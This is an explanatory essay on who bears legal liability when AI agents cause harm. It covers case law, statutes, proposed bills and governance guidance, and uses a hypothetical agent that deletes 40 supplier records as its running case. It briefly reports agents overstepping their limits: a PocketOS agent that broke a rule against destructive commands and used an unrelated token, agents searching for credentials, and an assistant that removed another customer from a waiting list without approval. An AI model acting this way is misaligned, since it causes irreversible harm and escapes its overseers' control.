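Companies also have to take reasonable care with their tools. Supporters of the deployer view argue that an agent can be treated as either staff or a tool, so the law needs no new category. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, compares agents to staff in a report based on interviews with 154 executives. According to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026), AWS advises companies to require human approval at first and give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, "like probation for a new hire."

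The best-known case is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares for travel to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the discount.

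Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal summarised this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Press reports, including one quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), wrongly attribute that phrase to the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the argument. He treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

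The decision gives the deployer view limited support. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information and took no action. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless, so the case doesn't show that a deployer must pay for every mistake its software makes.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, requires both to be persons, meaning individuals or organisations that can hold rights and owe duties. It treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An AI agent can't own money, agree to terms or defend a lawsuit, so it isn't a legal agent, even though people say it acts on their behalf.

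The supplier therefore can't sue the desktop agent, and the company can't recover its losses from it. Vicarious liability normally requires someone, such as an employee, to have committed a wrong, and a program can't commit one. The company is liable if the analyst was careless, or if managers were careless in choosing or limiting the agent. But if everyone took reasonable care and the agent still made a mistake, an outsider who has no contract with the company may have no claim.

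An employer is liable for a clerk's careless mistake even if the employer was careful, but may not be liable when an agent makes the same mistake. In 2024, two Yale law professors, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposed that courts hold the people and companies behind AI programs to objective standards of behaviour, since programs have no intentions for a court to examine. Courts could then ask whether the deletion would have been careless if a clerk had done it.

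Contracts are less of a problem, because American law already has rules for automated dealing. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party concerned.

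If the analyst's agent ordered 500 chairs instead of 50, the company couldn't cancel just because no employee had read the order. Under the 1999 act, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program can sometimes cancel, but that rule doesn't protect the company from its own program's mistakes.

The official commentary on the act calls an electronic agent a tool. It assumes that programs work within preset instructions, but it acknowledges that AI might change this and leaves courts to adapt the definition.

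A Singapore case shows where adapting the rules could be difficult. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void for mistake. That argument depended on whether the seller had known that the buyers were mistaken. Since no person had made the trades, the Court of Appeal examined what the program's author had known. It could do so because the program was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input. With a language model, there may be no person whose knowledge a court could examine in this way, because nobody wrote a rule for the specific decision the model made.

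### California bars one excuse

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't defend a claim by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses found no case in which this defence had succeeded, so the law is mainly a precaution. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared the law would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system's role. The final text allows evidence about what caused the harm, whether the defendant could have foreseen it, and how far someone else was at fault. Baker Botts, an American law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

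In the supplier case, a Californian company couldn't argue in its defence that the agent chose the 40 deletions by itself. It could still argue that a careful company wouldn't have foreseen the mistake, or that the comparison firm was more at fault. If the court agreed that the mistake was unforeseeable, a negligence claim would probably fail.

The law doesn't specify which of the deployer, the developer and the employee is responsible. All three could be defendants, because the employee also "used" the agent.

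### Blaming the analyst

The case for holding employees responsible starts with their own choices. The analyst picked the agent, gave it the job and let it work with full access rights. If the company had prohibited the agent, the company never had a chance to make it safe. Professionals already answer for their tools, so an accountant who signs off wrong figures is responsible even if a spreadsheet produced them. A bill proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis in 2025 relied on the same principle. According to VentureBeat, it would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their systems worked, while doctors, lawyers and engineers kept their usual duties.

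Making employees responsible also gives them a reason to check an agent's work, but it can put the blame on someone who had little power to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

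One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because of an indicator light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still focused on the operators' mistakes.

Responsibility was less one-sided in a more recent case. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had real control, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road.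 But Uber had created a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while monitoring a system that rarely required intervention.

The analyst's control over the supplier deletions depends on what the agent showed before it acted:

| What the agent showed | What the analyst could have known | What the analyst could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the original case | That the agent had permission to delete suppliers | Used another tool, asked for a list first or tried the job on a few records |
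| Deletion requests with supplier numbers | Which records would go, but not why they mattered | Refused, or looked up every pair |
| Pairs with the date of each supplier's last order | That the company still bought from both branches | Rejected the 40 pairs |

In the original case, the analyst decided whether to start the job and what instructions to give, but controlled very little after that. We could fairly ask why the analyst hadn't tested the agent on five records first, but it would be much less fair to treat the analyst like someone who had picked out 40 active suppliers and deleted them. Because of approval fatigue, even a click on "approve" would be weak evidence of careful review if it was the hundredth that day.

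The employer may also have contributed to the analyst's choice of tool. AWS's interviewers found organisations applying review procedures designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. Markovic reports that some teams stop asking for approval when approval for a two-week experiment takes a month. Such a company could still enforce its policy, but it would share responsibility for employees working around it.

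Employment law often limits what an employee has to pay. Under German case law, employees generally pay nothing for slight carelessness, part of the loss for ordinary carelessness, and usually all of it for gross carelessness. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an employer's insurer won the right to recover its costs from a careless lorry driver, but British insurers later agreed not to use this right in ordinary cases. For most employees, losing their job or reputation is a greater risk than having to pay.

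### Making developers share the cost

Unlike an analyst, who can change how one job runs, a developer can change how an agent behaves for every customer. Developers test their models, receive reports of failures and choose the default settings. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. At PocketOS, the agent broke a written rule against destructive commands and used a token from an unrelated file. Customers can restrict what such an agent is able to do, but they can't retrain its model.

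Developers' contracts tend to leave the cost with customers. In 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms limited each company's liability, in most cases, to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's terms also made the customer responsible for deciding when a person needed to review the output. If the company in the supplier case had paid £6,000 that year, it could recover at most £6,000 of the £30,000 it spent rebuilding its records, even if it proved the developer was at fault.

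The supplier never signed those terms, so they don't limit its claim. But American and English courts rarely award compensation for carelessness that causes a stranger only financial loss, so the supplier would have trouble recovering its borrowing costs from the developer. Developers do accept some risks when customers insist. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have agreed to protect business customers against certain copyright claims.

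The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, has written a model bill that would void terms in business contracts that pass a leading developer's liability to others. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and make developers, distributors and deployers *jointly and severally* liable. If a court found the company 50 per cent responsible for a £10,000 loss, the developer 30 per cent and the comparison firm 20 per cent, the victim could collect the whole £10,000 from any one of them. Whichever business paid would then have to recover the others' shares from them. If the comparison firm were bankrupt, the other two, not the victim, would bear its £2,000 share.

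A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had taken care, and would exempt deployers and users. It wouldn't cover smaller harms, such as 40 missing records.

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts say existing American law may not cover agents that go beyond their instructions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers liable under civil and criminal law for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out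 AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act is broader. Its discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026, followed by the draft. On 4 December it was still a draft with one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

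It might not help much in the supplier case either. The supplier is a third party, but the company is the developer's customer, so the company would probably still have to bear the £30,000. The developer could also argue that the deletions weren't unintended, because the analyst had asked for a merge and a merge removes records.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a renewed argument after incidents involving agents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has repeatedly said that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from agents, while several members of the European Parliament see gaps. The Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't give a person harmed by an agent a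 right to compensation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation without proving carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and the Directive excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, so it does not cover the deleted supplier records.

The main objection to making developers pay is that they often lack the crucial information. The evidence that two suppliers were separate branches was in the company's purchase history, which the developer never had. A developer that had to pay for every customer's mistake might also raise prices for everyone or remove useful functions. The case for sharing liability is therefore much stronger when the same fault affects many customers, such as an agent searching for other people's credentials, than when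 one company's job goes wrong because of a fact in its own files.

### When nobody had both knowledge and control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns while it operates can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either responsible for such behaviour, so society must either give up these machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

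The political theorist Dennis Thompson had identified a related difficulty in government in 1980, the *problem of many hands*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find one who deserves the blame for it. This doesn't require an unpredictable machine, only a divided job. The supplier case has both:

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The purpose of the job | Whether to start it, and the instructions |
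| Company's administrator | What the analyst's account could do | Permission to delete suppliers |
| Developer of the desktop agent | How such agents tend to fail | The agent's default settings |
| Comparison firm | The names and addresses | The list of pairs |

Nobody listed in the table knew that the 40 pairs were separate branches. Someone in purchasing probably did, but wasn't involved in the job.

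A small Australian incident in August 2026 raised the same problem in real life. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, so no person had decided on it, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

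One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the result. A dog's owner can be responsible for a bite, and an employer for a new clerk's mistake, without having foreseen that particular bite or mistake. The company in the supplier case couldn't have known that its agent would delete supplier 2217, but it could have known that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, and people chose to let this one delete records without a backup. This reply narrows the responsibility gap a good deal, because many apparent accidents involve an earlier human choice to take a risk.

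Another reply is that people can assign responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to answer for an autonomous weapon's actions. A company could similarly name its finance director as the owner of the desktop agent and promise to compensate suppliers for any harm the agent caused, even if no one was careless. Suppliers would then know whom to ask and who would pay.

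This settles who should pay more clearly than who is to blame. The finance director might have agreed to answer for the agent, taken every sensible precaution and done nothing wrong. A director who couldn't limit the agent's permissions or switch it off would be taking the blame for actions they couldn't control.

Assigning responsibility also becomes harder when agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions outside any single organisation's controls, and that no existing actor is responsible for some of the resulting risks. The company could write terms for the comparison firm, but not for a stranger's agent on the open internet.

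### What official guidance requires

Official guidance mostly favours assigning responsibility in advance. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber security agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which lists accountability among five kinds of risk. In its example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and something goes wrong. The organisation struggles to explain the outcome or decide who was responsible, because each agent had only a limited role and the logs are fragmented.

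The agencies tell organisations to "define legal accountability and risk ownership" for agents in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They say a person should approve actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, including "deletion of critical records", and that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

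The advice isn't binding, and the agencies don't say whether the responsible person should be an executive, a system owner or the employee who started the job. A company could therefore technically follow the advice by making every analyst responsible for their own agents.

Singapore announced a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) emphasised that "humans are ultimately accountable". Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's powers before using it, choose which of its actions a person must approve, and train the people who use it. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that they should also divide responsibilities clearly between developers, deployers, operators and end users.

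Singapore updated the framework on 20 May. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), the update draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and expands the guidance on human accountability and on risks from several agents working together. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it also covers other firms' agents and automation bias. Both matter in the supplier case, because the analyst relied on another firm's agent without knowing it, and an approval step would have helped only if the analyst had examined the list critically. The framework is guidance for organisations, so it doesn't give the supplier a legal claim.

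The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on deployers, but those on oversight and logs apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A company whose provider keeps logs for only 30 days would have to download copies.

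The requirement for authority and support partly addresses Elish's concern, because a company can't comply by assigning oversight to someone who has no power to intervene. But the amendment that postponed the duty to inform workers also postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

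An agent that merges supplier records wouldn't normally be high-risk, so Article 26 wouldn't cover it even then. The Act is also unclear about shadow AI. It defines a deployer as someone who uses a system "under its authority", and an employer could argue that an agent installed by an employee against the rules isn't under the employer's authority.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Blaming employees is easier to justify if they can usually spot a bad action in time, but the experiments on approval suggest that they often can't. Supporters of the deployer view assume that somebody was careless in nearly every serious incident, so ordinary negligence law will cover it. PocketOS fits that assumption, since a token for managing web domains could delete a database, but nobody seems to have checked how often the assumption holds across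 a large sample of incidents.

Whether liability would make developers improve their agents or merely restrict them is also an empirical question. The broad developer liability that the American bills propose isn't in force, so there is little to measure. AB 316 has applied for less than a year and doesn't change the rules on fault.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. If all sides accepted that the analyst, the company and both developers had taken reasonable care, somebody would still have to bear the supplier's borrowing costs. People who think whoever profits from a risky tool should pay for its accidents would choose the company, or the company and the developers together. The costs would stay with the supplier under the view that nobody should have to pay for another's loss unless they were at fault.

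People divide differently over blame. Matthias's argument depends on the principle that it is unjust to blame someone for what they couldn't foresee or control. A person can accept that principle and still support making the company pay, since compensation doesn't have to imply guilt. Someone who rejects it may think an executive who agreed to answer for the agent should resign over the deletions, even if nobody could have prevented them.
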